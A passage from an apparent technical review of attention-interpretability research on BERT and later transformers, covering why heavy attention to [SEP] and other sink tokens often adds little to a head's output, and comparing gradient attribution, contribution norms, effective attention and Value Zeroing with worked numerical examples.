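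*Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) applied integrated gradients to BERT's attention weights. The method scales a layer's weights up from zero to their actual values in 20 steps, averages the gradient for each weight over those steps, and multiplies the average by the weight. This addresses both the flatness problem and the difference between the effect per unit of weight and the total effect. In the paper's example, a version of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI correctly judges that two sentences contradict each other. One head places relatively large weights on [SEP], but these get low scores, while the connections between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second get the highest. This agrees with Clark and colleagues, although the published comparison covers only one head and one sentence pair.

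### Removing attention and moving it

The formula g_i · f(x_j) describes what happens when one weight changes and all the others stay the same. Softmax does not allow this, because any attention that leaves [SEP] has to go to other tokens. If a small amount of weight ε moves from [SEP] to token j, the loss changes by about

ε g_i · (f(x_j) − f(x_SEP))

If f(x_SEP) is close to zero, this is about ε g_i · f(x_j), which depends on the token that receives the weight and can be large.

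For example, suppose g_i is (2, 1) and the transformed vectors are (0.1, 0) for [SEP], (1.5, 1) for word A and (−1, 2) for word B. The gradients with respect to the three weights are 0.2, 4 and 0.

| Change to token i's attention | Approximate change in loss |
|---|---|
| Take 0.1 from [SEP] and give it to no token | −0.02 |
| Move 0.1 from [SEP] to word B | −0.02 |
| Move 0.1 from [SEP] to word A | +0.38 |

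The gradient for [SEP] predicts the effect in the first row, but softmax attention cannot make that change. Moving the weight to word B has the same effect, while moving it to word A has an effect 19 times as large. Clark and colleagues' result therefore shows that the vector a head takes from [SEP] hardly matters for predicting masked words, but not that the head could attend to other tokens instead without harm. If the no-op explanation is right, attending to other tokens should often do harm, because it would add irrelevant vectors to the output that attending to [SEP] keeps out.

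Clark and colleagues could have included the constraint by taking the gradient with respect to the scores that go into softmax. Agarwal and colleagues derive this version too:

∂L/∂s_ij = α_ij (g_i · f(x_j) − Σ_l α_il g_i · f(x_l))

The sum is the attention-weighted average of g_i · f(x_l) over all tokens. If token i gives 0.9 of its attention to [SEP] and 0.1 to word A, this average is 0.58, and the gradient for the score of [SEP] is 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.58), or about −0.34. The gradient with respect to the weight is positive, which suggests that more attention to [SEP] would slightly raise the loss. The gradient with respect to the score is negative because the extra attention would come from word A, and this shift would lower the loss.

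But the score gradient can also miss large effects. If [SEP] already has 99.9% of the attention and word A has the rest, the gradient for either score is only about 0.004 in size, because a small change in a score barely changes any weight. Moving a tenth of the attention to word A would still raise the loss by about 0.38. For heads that attend almost entirely to [SEP], the only reliable way to find the effect of moving attention elsewhere is to move it and measure the result.

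*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* reports such an experiment on the small trained head with the dedicated default token. After the output matrix, the default token's value vector is about 125 times shorter than an ordinary token's. The table gives the model's mean squared error on its task after each change.

| Change | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the dedicated token's value to zero | 0.019 |
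| Remove attention to the dedicated token and rescale the other weights to sum to 1 | 0.144 |
| Give the dedicated token an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |

Setting the value to zero has the same effect as removing the weight without giving it to other tokens, which is the change that Clark and colleagues' gradient describes. This makes no difference here, but removing the attention and rescaling the other weights makes the error more than seven times as large. For a head that gives its default token 90% of its attention, rescaling multiplies every other weight by ten. Trained vision transformers show the same contrast. Setting the value of a no-op sink to zero hardly affects the final image representation, while removing attention to the sink is much more disruptive. Vision transformers are bidirectional, like BERT, but they process images, so they show only that a bidirectional model can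 behave this way.

The last row of the table concerns yet another quantity, the effect of changing the vector that the sink supplies. The gradient of the loss with respect to f(x_SEP) is

Σ_i α_i,SEP g_i

This sum runs over all the tokens that attend to [SEP], so it can be large even when the gradient for each attention weight is close to zero. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, measured a related gradient, with respect to the vector that enters the attention computation at each position, in left-to-right models including Llama and Qwen. At the first token, where these models have their sink, it was typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the key and value vectors, with the larger share from the value vectors. Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for BERT, but the formula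 holds for any attention head. A small gradient for attention to [SEP] therefore does not mean that changing the vector at [SEP] would have little effect on BERT's predictions.

The gradient test cannot show whether f(x_SEP) is short or points in a direction that does not affect the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues made a similar point in 2020, when they wrote that it was unclear whether a large weight on [SEP] results in the head collecting little information. They attributed the puzzle of large weights with little effect to looking only at weights, and they measured the length of the transformed vectors directly.

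## Vector norms: how a heavily attended token can add almost nothing

You could safely read contributions off an attention map if all the transformed vectors in a head had the same length. In 2020 Kobayashi and colleagues checked whether they do, and proposed measuring the contribution norm ||αf(x)|| instead, which is the length of the vector a token adds. They used Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the 768 squared entries. Since the attention weight α is never negative, ||αf(x)|| is α times ||f(x)||, the length of the transformed vector.

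### A worked example

Suppose a head distributes one token's attention over [SEP], a verb and one other word.

| Token | Weight | Length of f(x) | Contribution norm | Share of the summed norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 15% |
| Verb | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 | 64% |
| Other word | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 21% |

[SEP] would look 3.5 times as important as the verb on an attention map, even though the verb's contribution norm is more than four times that of [SEP].

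The weight on [SEP] still has a large effect. Without [SEP], softmax would divide all the attention between the two words. Their weights would keep their 2:1 ratio but rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and their contribution norms would rise to 2 and 0.67. Each word would add 3.3 times as much as before.

This holds for any head. Let ȳ_i be the output the head would produce for token i from the other tokens alone, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1:

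ȳ_i = Σ_{j≠SEP} [α_ij / (1 − α_i,SEP)] f(x_j)

The actual output is then

y_i = α_i,SEP f(x_SEP) + (1 − α_i,SEP) ȳ_i

If f(x_SEP) is close to zero, the first term is negligible and the head outputs approximately (1 − α_i,SEP) ȳ_i. Attention to [SEP] then scales the head's output without changing the relative weights of the other tokens. In the example, the scaling factor is 0.3. For an input with two [SEP] tokens, α_i,SEP is their combined weight and f(x_SEP) is the weighted average of their transformed vectors.

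Raising the score of [SEP] lowers the volume without changing the mixture ȳ_i, because softmax reduces every other token's weight by the same proportion. In the example, raising the score by 2 would increase the weight of [SEP] from 0.7 to about 0.95 and reduce the volume from 0.3 to about 0.05. Some later models give each head an explicit gate to control the volume.

How short does f(x_SEP) have to be for the head to do nothing? *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* gives a bound. If a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on one token and its output has length at most δ, the length of that token's vector is at most

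(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest vector in the head. Take V = 3 and δ = 0.1. With 99% of the weight on the token, its vector can be no longer than 0.13. With 70%, the limit is 1.43, almost half of V, because the remaining tokens have enough weight to cancel a fairly long vector. A no-op therefore requires a short vector only in heads that put nearly all their attention on one token. In other heads it has to be measured.

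### Measurements in BERT-base

Kobayashi and colleagues ran uncased BERT-base on the Wikipedia data released by Clark and colleagues. The data consists of 992 sequences with an average of 122 tokens each.

The coefficient of variation of ||f(x)|| within a head (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.22 over the 144 heads, so the length of a transformed vector typically lies between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average for its head. Layer 2 contained both the most uniform head, with a coefficient of 0.12, and the least uniform, in which lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

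An average coefficient of variation of 0.22 doesn't rule out [SEP] vectors short enough to offset the attention that [SEP] receives, which in the middle layers is more than 32 times an even share. It isn't evidence for such vectors either. The two [SEP] tokens make up less than 2% of a sequence, so they hardly affect the coefficient. If both their vectors had length zero and those of the other 120 tokens all had the same length, the coefficient would be only 0.13.

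For more direct evidence, Kobayashi and colleagues added up the weights and contribution norms for each type of token in each layer. The weights matched Clark and colleagues' result, but the contribution norms of [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas were generally small. They concluded that BERT collects little information from [SEP] and that this supports the no-op reading.

They then compared α with ||f(x)|| directly, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is −1 if the largest weights always go to the shortest vectors, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

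| Attended token | Rank correlation of α and length of f(x) |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| Other tokens | −0.06 |

In most heads, large attention weights on [SEP] went with short vectors, which largely offset them. [CLS], periods and commas followed a similar but weaker pattern, and other tokens showed no clear pattern.

The correlation pools all 144 heads. Within one head, f(x_SEP) is the same for every token that attends to a given [SEP], and each sequence has only two [SEP] tokens. Much of the variation in the length of f(x_SEP) is therefore probably between heads, and the −0.69 mostly reflects that heads with more attention on [SEP] have shorter vectors for it, as the no-op reading predicts. Another possible explanation is that these heads produce short vectors for every token. In that case, the other tokens would have both low weights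 and short vectors in these heads, which would push the correlation for those tokens above zero. The measured value is −0.06, which does not support this explanation.

The paper is also inconsistent about which quantities it correlates. The table of correlations gives them as α and ||f(x)||, while the appendix gives them as a token's average weight and its average contribution norm. The contribution norm already contains the weight as a factor, so a correlation of −0.69 between weight and contribution norm would be a much stronger result. It would mean that the more attention [SEP] receives, the less it contributes in absolute terms.

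The number of data points favors the table's description. The table reports 17,443,296 values for [CLS], one for each of the 121,134 tokens attending to it in each of the 144 heads. Averaging as the appendix defines it would give one value per sequence in each head, or 142,848 in total.

### Why some transformed vectors are short

A transformed vector f(x) can be short because x is short or because f shrinks it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the length of x varies much less than the length of f(x). The average coefficient of variation was 0.12 for x and 0.22 for f(x). If the two sources of variation were independent, the length of x would account for roughly 30% of the variance in the length of f(x), and f would account for the rest.

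Layer normalization explains why the length of x varies so little. It gives every vector a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and therefore a length of √768, or about 27.7, before the learned γ and β make the lengths differ somewhat. Among the vectors entering the heads of layer 7, the shortest is more than half as long as the average. Lengths are more uneven in layer 12, where they range from 4 to 33. A [SEP] vector therefore usually has a fairly normal length when it enters a head.

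The function f, by contrast, stretches some directions more than others. The singular values of a matrix measure this stretching, and in the heads that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, the largest was at least 1.8 times the smallest. The head also reduces each vector from 768 numbers to 64, so it discards any part of x outside the directions that W_V preserves. A long vector that lies mostly in the discarded directions therefore produces a short output.

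Because f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O includes the value bias b_V, a vector that W_V maps to zero still produces the output b_V W_O. For [SEP] to produce a zero output, xW_V has to be close to −b_V. The length of f(x_SEP) therefore depends on both the [SEP] vector and the head's parameters, so the same vector can produce almost no output in one head but a larger one in another in the same layer.

The bias also makes the division of the output among tokens partly a convention. The attention weights sum to 1, so the head adds b_V W_O to every output however it distributes its attention. Kobayashi and colleagues count this constant as part of each token's contribution, in proportion to its weight. Counting it separately would change every norm. Their choice is sensible for the no-op question, because a head leaves a token's representation nearly unchanged only if the head's whole output, including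 the constant, is close to zero.

### Common words also have short vectors

Of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary, the period is the second most common in the training data, the comma the third, [SEP] the 28th and [CLS] the 50th. Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that BERT reduces the contribution of common words in general by giving them short transformed vectors.

For every token in the data, they averaged α and ||f(x)|| over all heads and compared the results with the word's frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word. The rank correlation was 0.75 for ||f(x)|| and 0.06 for α, so rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors but overall receive about as much attention as common words. Without the special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 for ||f(x)|| and 0.28 for α. The separators alone therefore don't explain the link between rarity and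 vector length, and among ordinary words the rarer ones also get somewhat more attention.

If common words generally have short vectors, the short vector of [SEP] is not in itself evidence that it has a special role as a default target for attention. Unlike a common word such as "the", the separators also receive heavy attention. Frequency may help explain their short vectors, but not the attention they receive.

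The frequency effect may also depend on model size. In their 2021 follow-up, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much of a token's updated vector comes from other tokens. In BERT-base, common words took in relatively more from their context than rare words. The pattern was stronger in BERT-large, but four smaller BERT models showed no relationship or the opposite one. This measure differs from ||f(x)||, so these findings do not contradict the 0.75 result, but that result may not hold for smaller models.

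### The end-of-sentence token in translation

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested contribution norms on a task with known answers: matching German words to their English translations. They trained a transformer to translate from German to English on proceedings of the European Parliament. Its encoder processes the German sentence, its decoder generates the English one, and some of the decoder's heads attend to the German tokens. Researchers had already tried to match words using the attention weights of such heads, with poor results.

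For each English word, Kobayashi and colleagues picked the German word with the largest attention weight and the one with the largest contribution norm, then compared both choices with human alignments. They measured the alignment error rate, where lower is better. They scored each layer in two ways because early layers tend to attend to the German counterpart of the English word the decoder has just received, and later layers to the counterpart of the word it is about to write. The table gives the error rate in the best layer, averaged over five training runs.

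| Model and English word | By weight | By norm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 heads per layer, word just received | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| 4 heads per layer, word about to be written | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| 8 heads per layer, word just received | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| 8 heads per layer, word about to be written | 49.3 | 43.4 |

Norms do better in all four comparisons. That consistency is convincing, although the first difference is modest given that the weight-based score had a standard deviation of 3.7 across runs. The best norm-based score also beats one program built for word alignment, fast_align (28.4), but not another, GIZA++ (21.0).

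The improvement comes from the token that marks the end of the German sentence. Like [SEP] in BERT, it often has a large weight and a short transformed vector. Kobayashi and colleagues counted a word aligned with this token as having no alignment, so the weight-based method missed a correct alignment whenever the end token received more attention than the right German word. The comparison therefore largely measures how often a token that adds almost nothing has the highest weight.

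Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, measured this in the same kind of German–English model. In the best layer, alignments to the end token or the final punctuation mark made up 38.7% of the errors in weight-based alignment for the word just received, and 60.6% for the word about to be written. The end token's value vector had almost zero length in every head they examined.

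They also trained the model five times from different random starting points. In one run, the final full stop, rather than the end token, had the near-zero value vector. The choice of token thus depends partly on chance. We'd expect this if the heads only need some token that is always present and whose value vector can safely be near zero. It would be harder to explain if the model needed specific information stored at the end token.

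In German-to-English translation, the decoder's cross-attention heads read the German sentence, and the decoder adds their output to a vector that already represents the English text so far. When these heads attend to a German token whose vector is short, they add little, so the next word depends more on the English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà give the example of "ladies and gentlemen", where "gentlemen" is easy to predict from the words before it. At that word, the heads attended strongly to the end of the German sentence and their output was short. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also added noise to the German and the English inputs in turn, and found that the prediction of "gentlemen" depended heavily on the English. This is only one sentence, but it shows heads adding little where the information they could supply is not needed.

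### Short sink vectors in later models

Researchers have since found short vectors at attention sinks in much larger models. Su and colleagues treat these short vectors as key observational evidence for the no-op explanation. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared value vectors in five left-to-right models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The first token's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary value vector in the same head.

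Masked diffusion language models show the same pattern. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 other tokens from each of two such models, LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, the average value vector had length 2.36 at sink tokens and 7.60 at other tokens. In Dream, the lengths were 3.15 and 7.79.

These vectors are short but not zero. If a LLaDA head gave 70% of its attention to a sink with a value vector of average length for sinks and 30% to ordinary tokens, the sink would still account for 42% of the summed norms. These studies measured the value vector before the output matrix, which could lengthen or shorten it. The average could also combine sinks that have near-zero vectors with sinks that have longer ones.

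Because sinks in diffusion models move around, Zhang and colleagues added an extra token to their own models to serve as a permanent sink. Every other token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so it cannot collect information from the text. In models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, this token received a large share of the attention in the middle layers, where its value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens.

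The extra token also improved results on most benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the smaller model's score rose from 44.7% to 55.5%. Zhang and colleagues then trained a version in which the token's value vector was exactly zero in every layer, and it scored 55.7%. The two versions scored within one percentage point of each other on all five benchmarks in this comparison. This is strong evidence that an empty target can be useful, although the token was designed for this purpose, whereas BERT's [SEP] can attend to the whole text.

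### Totals and single tokens

Kobayashi and colleagues' layer-by-layer figures are totals for each type of token, and some types are much more common than others. An average sequence has one [CLS] token, two [SEP] tokens, about ten periods and commas, and more than a hundred other tokens.

Suppose that in a 128-token input, the two [SEP] tokens get 0.3 of the attention each and have transformed vectors of length 0.5, while the other 126 tokens share the remaining 0.4 and have vectors of length 3. Multiplying each length by its attention weight and summing gives 0.3 for [SEP] and 1.2 for everything else, so [SEP] supplies 20% of the total. But each [SEP] still contributes 0.15, about 16 times the average for the other tokens, which is just under 0.01.

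Both ways of counting are correct, but they measure different things. The total measures how much of a head's output comes from [SEP], which is what matters for the no-op reading. But a small total does not show that BERT "pays poor attention to special tokens", as the paper's abstract puts it, if that means less attention than to other individual tokens.

The head's output also has to be compared with the vector it is added to. In their 2021 follow-up, Kobayashi and colleagues extended the norms to the residual connection and layer normalization. They calculated what share of a token's new vector comes from other tokens, as opposed to the token itself:

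| What the calculation includes | Share from other tokens in BERT-base |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Contribution norms of the heads | 85.2% |
| Also the residual connection | 22.3% |
| Also layer normalization | 18.8% |

The residual connection makes by far the largest difference. Attention changes a token much less than the weights suggest, partly because so much of the weight goes to short vectors. A [SEP] token that supplies a fifth of a head's output supplies a much smaller part of the attending token's new vector. A head can therefore come close to a no-op more easily, because its output only has to be small relative to the token's long existing vector.

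### Direction and cancellation

Two vectors of the same length can reinforce each other or cancel out, but their contribution norms are the same in both cases. In the worked example, the summed norm of 0.94 is the length of the head's output only if all three vectors point the same way. If the two word vectors point the same way and [SEP] points the opposite way, [SEP] shortens the output from 0.80 to 0.66. If the two word vectors point in opposite directions, their sum has length 0.4, and the 0.14 from [SEP] becomes a sizable part of the result.

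This limitation does more damage to some conclusions than to others. Zhang and colleagues use the triangle inequality, by which the head's output can never be longer than the summed norms:

||y_i|| ≤ Σ_j α_ij ||f(x_j)||

Norms are better evidence that [SEP] adds little to a head's output than that a particular word adds a lot. Deleting the term αf(x_SEP) while leaving the other weights alone changes the output by exactly ||αf(x_SEP)||, so if that norm is small, the change is small whatever the vector's direction. A large norm is weaker evidence for a word's effect because another contribution may cancel the word's own.

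A vector's length may still be a poor guide to its importance. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) raise two objections to using norms. First, norms ignore direction. The vectors that enter an attention layer tend to point in similar directions, but the transformed vectors are much more spread out, especially in the first layers, so their orientation affects the sum. Second, Euclidean length squares each entry, so a few very large coordinates can determine nearly all of it. A vector without them would count as short even if its other entries carried information that later layers use. Ferrando and colleagues instead measure how close each transformed vector is to the layer's output.

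Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much direction matters in the left-to-right model Llama-3.1-8B. They projected each token's contribution onto the output of the whole attention layer, giving a score that is positive if the token reinforces the output and negative if it opposes it. For tokens after the first, weight times relative length explained 58% of the variance in this score, and weight times direction explained 83%. For the first token, the sink, weight times relative length explained only 16%.

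The score includes direction by definition, so those percentages alone do not show that it measures importance better. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore removed tokens that each measure ranked as important or unimportant and recorded the effect on the model's predictions. Norms predicted the effect better than attention weights did, and the score with direction predicted it best. However, they left sinks out of the main test, so it provides little evidence about how to measure a sink.

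They also found that the first token's value vectors point slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, where 0 would be expected by chance and −1 would mean exactly opposite. Mudarisov and colleagues report medians of −0.1 to −0.2 in all five of their models. A sink of this kind subtracts a little from what the other tokens add.

The volume control is therefore only approximate when the sink's vector is not zero. Write α for the weight on the sink, s for the length of its transformed vector, κ for the length of ȳ, and γ for the dot product of the two vectors. The length of the output is

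||y|| = √(α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²)

and it is shortest at

α = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + s²)

Suppose the sink's vector is half as long as ȳ and their cosine is −0.2. The output is shortest at a weight of 0.76, where it is 0.41 times as long as ȳ. More attention to the sink then lengthens the output, up to 0.5 times the length of ȳ at a weight of 1. This increase would occur even if the two vectors were perpendicular, with the minimum at a weight of 0.8. The opposing direction, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone give as the cause, only strengthens it. For a nearly empty sink like the [SEP] in the worked example, the minimum is at about 0.98, so this increase hardly matters.

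Even a short sink vector can matter for predictions. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually scaled the first token's value vector down to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model became steadily worse at predicting text. They suggest that the sink cancels the small contributions that add up when a head gives a little attention to many irrelevant tokens. But *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value to zero only in heads that gave it more than 75% of their attention on average, and concluded that the value carries no useful information there.

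The two results are compatible if the sink's value matters mainly in heads that attend less strongly to the sink, where other tokens still add something for it to cancel. Both results come from left-to-right models, and the direction of f(x_SEP) could be different in BERT. The direction would matter little for the head's own output if the norm were close to zero, but the published rank correlations and category totals do not show how many of BERT's heads have norms that small.

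## Other measures of contribution, and how to read attention maps

Contribution norms replace the attention map with a map of vector lengths. Other methods either keep the weights but remove the part that cannot affect a head's output, or measure a token's contribution after later parts of the layer have acted on it. The results mostly indicate that raw weights overstate the contribution of [SEP], but they vary more on [CLS] and on how much tokens contribute to each other.

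### Effective attention

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that for long inputs, a head's output doesn't determine its attention weights, because many different sets of weights give the same output.

The proof comes down to counting. Suppose we change the weights that token i gives to the n tokens by d_1, …, d_n. The head's output stays the same if

Σ_j d_j f(x_j) = 0

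Each f(x_j) has 768 entries, but the head computes it from a value vector of only 64 numbers, so this condition amounts to at most 64 independent equations in n unknowns. At least n − 64 independent directions of change therefore leave the output the same, which means at least 64 directions for an input of 128 tokens and 448 for an input of 512. All the changes that satisfy the condition form the null space.

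Softmax weights must also sum to 1, which adds one equation and leaves at least n − 65 directions. The weights cannot be negative, but they all start out positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed. Brunner and colleagues note that the step may have to be tiny if nearly all the weight is on one token. This applies to a head that gives [SEP] 99% of its attention, because the weights on the other tokens are already close to zero.

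Brunner and colleagues compute effective attention by splitting each row of weights into a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it, then discarding the first part. The remaining part gives exactly the same output. The table shows a simplified head whose transformed vectors have one number each.

| | [SEP] | Verb | Other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
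| f(x) | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Effective attention | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Effective attention if f(x) of the other word is −1 | 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.07 |

The original weights give an output of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.57, and the effective weights also give 0.57. But the effective weights add up to only 0.35, and one in the last row is negative. They therefore cannot be read as shares of a whole, and the head usually could not have produced them. Brunner and colleagues considered restricting effective attention to valid softmax weights, but decided against it because this would no longer cleanly separate what affects the output from what does not.

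On Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the correlation between raw and effective attention fell as inputs got longer. In effective attention, the middle-layer peak for [SEP] disappeared, as did the sharp peak for periods and commas in the last layers. Periods and commas generally received more effective attention than [CLS] or [SEP]. Brunner and colleagues concluded that the [SEP] peak is irrelevant to the output of the middle layers, which fits the no-op reading.

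Part of this fall comes from the method itself, however. If a head gave all its attention to one token, effective attention would leave that token a share between 0 and 1. Summed over all tokens, these shares equal the number of independent directions among the transformed vectors, which is at most 64. In a 128-token input the shares therefore average at most one half, so a tall spike on an ordinary token would typically lose at least half its height. The disappearance of the [SEP] peak looks like a larger fall than that, but attention to an empty vector does not explain the whole difference between the two charts.

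One of two objections Kobayashi and colleagues raised in 2020 is that the result depends on the length of the input. With 64 tokens or fewer, the transformed vectors can all be linearly independent. If they are, the null space contains only the zero vector, and effective attention equals raw attention. Suppose an input has two tokens, [SEP] with the transformed vector (0.01, 0) and a word with (0, 3). Any change in the weights changes the output, so [SEP] keeps its full weight although it adds almost nothing.

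Their other objection is that effective attention does not account for scale, since it reflects only whether a weight cancels out. If all the transformed vectors in a head became a thousand times shorter, the head would do almost nothing, but its effective attention would not change. This seriously limits its use for the no-op question, which is whether a head's output is small. Contribution norms reflect the difference in both cases.

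### Attention to [SEP] on GLUE tasks

Brunner and colleagues called their evidence initial. Sun and Marasović (2021) ran a wider test in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeating Kovaleva and colleagues' analyses with effective attention. They fine-tuned BERT-base normally on five GLUE tasks and computed effective attention only at test time. They then used Kovaleva and colleagues' image classifier to sort 1,000 maps into the five patterns. The table combines the two patterns that have vertical stripes, with and without a diagonal.

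| Task | Standard attention | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 43.1% | 14.3% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 46.7% | 16.6% |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 37.3% | 14.2% |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 43.1% | 8.5% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 17.6% | 15.4% |

The figures are percentages of maps, not of attention. The QNLI figure for standard attention may be a copying error, because that row of the original table matches the RTE row in four of the five patterns and adds up to 100.3%. The classifier was also trained on standard maps, so it may be less reliable on effective ones, which can contain negative values. On the four tasks other than SST-2, many of the stripes were replaced by blocks, the pattern in which tokens attend to tokens in their own sentence.

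Sun and Marasović also looked directly at the weights, but only for attention from [CLS] in the last layer. With standard attention, [SEP] was one of the two most attended token types on every task except QNLI. With effective attention, it stayed in the top two only on SST-2, and mostly nouns, verbs and pronouns took its place on the other tasks. Punctuation also lost weight.

The SST-2 exception makes sense because its sentences average 25 tokens, and effective attention should normally equal standard attention below 65 tokens. But the MRPC inputs that Brunner and colleagues used elsewhere in their study average only 58 tokens, so attention should not have changed for many of those either. Padding may be responsible. Programs often pad short inputs to a fixed length with filler tokens that receive no attention, and Sun and Marasović set a maximum length of 128. If Sun and Marasović included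 the filler vectors when calculating effective attention, the null space would be larger and effective attention could shift weight from [SEP] to filler. This explanation is incomplete, since the same padding should have affected SST-2 as well. A rerun without padding would show how much of the fall in attention to [SEP] was due to padding.

[CLS] kept its weight under effective attention. This contradicts an observation Brunner and colleagues made on a single example and differs from Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that [CLS] has small contribution norms. Sun and Marasović suggest that [CLS] matters for the task and [SEP] only for pretraining, but pretraining also uses [CLS] for next-sentence prediction. The models also differ, since Kobayashi and colleagues did not fine-tune theirs.

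Another possible reason is that the two measures treat short vectors differently. If the transformed vector of [CLS] is short but points in a direction that no other token's vector shares, changing the other weights could not make up for removing it. Effective attention would then leave the weight of [CLS] intact, even though its contribution norm is small. If the vector of [SEP] were equally short but similar in direction to those of many words, effective attention would remove most of its weight. Nobody seems to have checked whether the vectors differ in this way.

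### From the head to the whole layer

A token's contribution also passes through other parts of the layer, which can enlarge it, shrink it or remove it. The 2021 norms of Kobayashi and colleagues cover the whole attention block, up to and including the first layer normalization. Normalization looks hard to divide among tokens because it acts on their sum, but there is an exact way to do it. If u is a sum of vectors u_j, one from each token, then

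LN(u) = Σ_j g(u_j) + β, where g(u_j) = γ ⊙ (u_j − m(u_j)) / s(u)

Here u_j is what token j supplies through all twelve heads together, plus the incoming vector x_i when j is the token being updated. The standard deviation s(u) is computed from the sum u over all tokens, so it is the same for every token. The length of g(u_j) measures token j's contribution. A token that only added 5 to all 768 numbers would now correctly score zero, and contributions from different heads can cancel before the length is measured.

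By this measure, other tokens supply less than a fifth of a token's new vector on average. The results are grouped by the type of token receiving information, so they do not show how much [SEP] supplies. [CLS] takes in a relatively large amount of context in BERT's later layers, where Clark and colleagues had found that it attends broadly. Its share of context peaks in one of the last two layers in BERT-base but in the first layer in RoBERTa. Kobayashi and colleagues link the difference to next-sentence prediction, which RoBERTa's training leaves out.

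Ferrando and colleagues use the same decomposition but replace length with closeness to the block's output. Write y for that output and t_j for token j's part of it, and let |·| be the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Token j's score, before the scores are scaled to sum to 1, is

max(0, |y| − |y − t_j|)

This score can never exceed |t_j|, so a token with a near-zero vector scores close to zero, as it does with norms. The two measures differ when a token's vector points away from the output, because this score is then always zero, even if the vector is long and cancels much of what the other tokens add. The sinks in Llama and similar models point slightly away from other tokens, so this score could miss part of their effect.

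Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, go further and include the feed-forward network, which cannot be split exactly into parts for each token. Their method, Value Zeroing, works by deletion:

1. Run one layer normally and record the output vector of token i.
2. Set token j's value vector to zero in all twelve heads, keeping every attention weight as it was.
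3. Run the rest of the layer and measure the cosine distance between the new output vector and the original.

A large distance means token i depends heavily on token j in that layer. Mohebbi and colleagues keep the token because deleting it would change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights.

The test of Value Zeroing used sentences in which one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the masked word must be "do" rather than "does" because "pictures" is plural. BERT got 96% of these cases right before fine-tuning and 99% after, so it must use information from the deciding word at some point. Raw attention weights identified that word less well than random scores did. Contribution norms did much better, and Value Zeroing did best among the measures of mixing within a layer.

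Attention to special tokens and punctuation can easily produce a result worse than random. If [CLS], [SEP] and the final period take 70% of the masked word's attention in a ten-token input, the other seven tokens get an average of 4.3% each, while random scores would give each of them 10%. The deciding word would need more than twice the average weight of those seven tokens to match chance.

Value Zeroing provides little evidence about special tokens. In one example, attention-based scores are concentrated on [CLS], while Value Zeroing highlights "pictures", the word that determines the verb. Blanking out "pictures" reduces the model's confidence in the correct verb almost to zero. The task does not use the final [CLS] vector, so attention to [CLS] is not just a by-product of a classifier that reads it.

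### Where the measures disagree

Mohebbi and colleagues dispute Kobayashi and colleagues' conclusion that BERT mixes little context into each token. The residual connection carries a vector that already contains context from earlier layers, so counting it all as the token's own information understates the mixing. Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. The share from other tokens describes how much one layer changes a vector, not how much context the vector contains.

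Researchers also disagree about which measure best predicts a model's behavior. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) added the second layer normalization to the norms but left out the direct effect of the feed-forward network. It combined the layers by rollout, which multiplies the layers' tables of contributions to trace every path from an input token to the final vector, and compared the results with gradient-based importance scores. Mohebbi and colleagues compared rollout scores with the drop in the right answer's probability when they blanked out each token. The table gives rank correlations for fine-tuned BERT from both studies.

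| Measure | Modarressi and colleagues: gradients, SST-2 | Mohebbi and colleagues: blanking out, agreement sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Contribution norms | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Norms with residual connection | 0.73 | −0.05 |
| Norms with residual connection and first normalization | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | −0.09 |
| Ferrando and colleagues' measure | not tested | 0.19 |
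| Value Zeroing | not tested | 0.31 |

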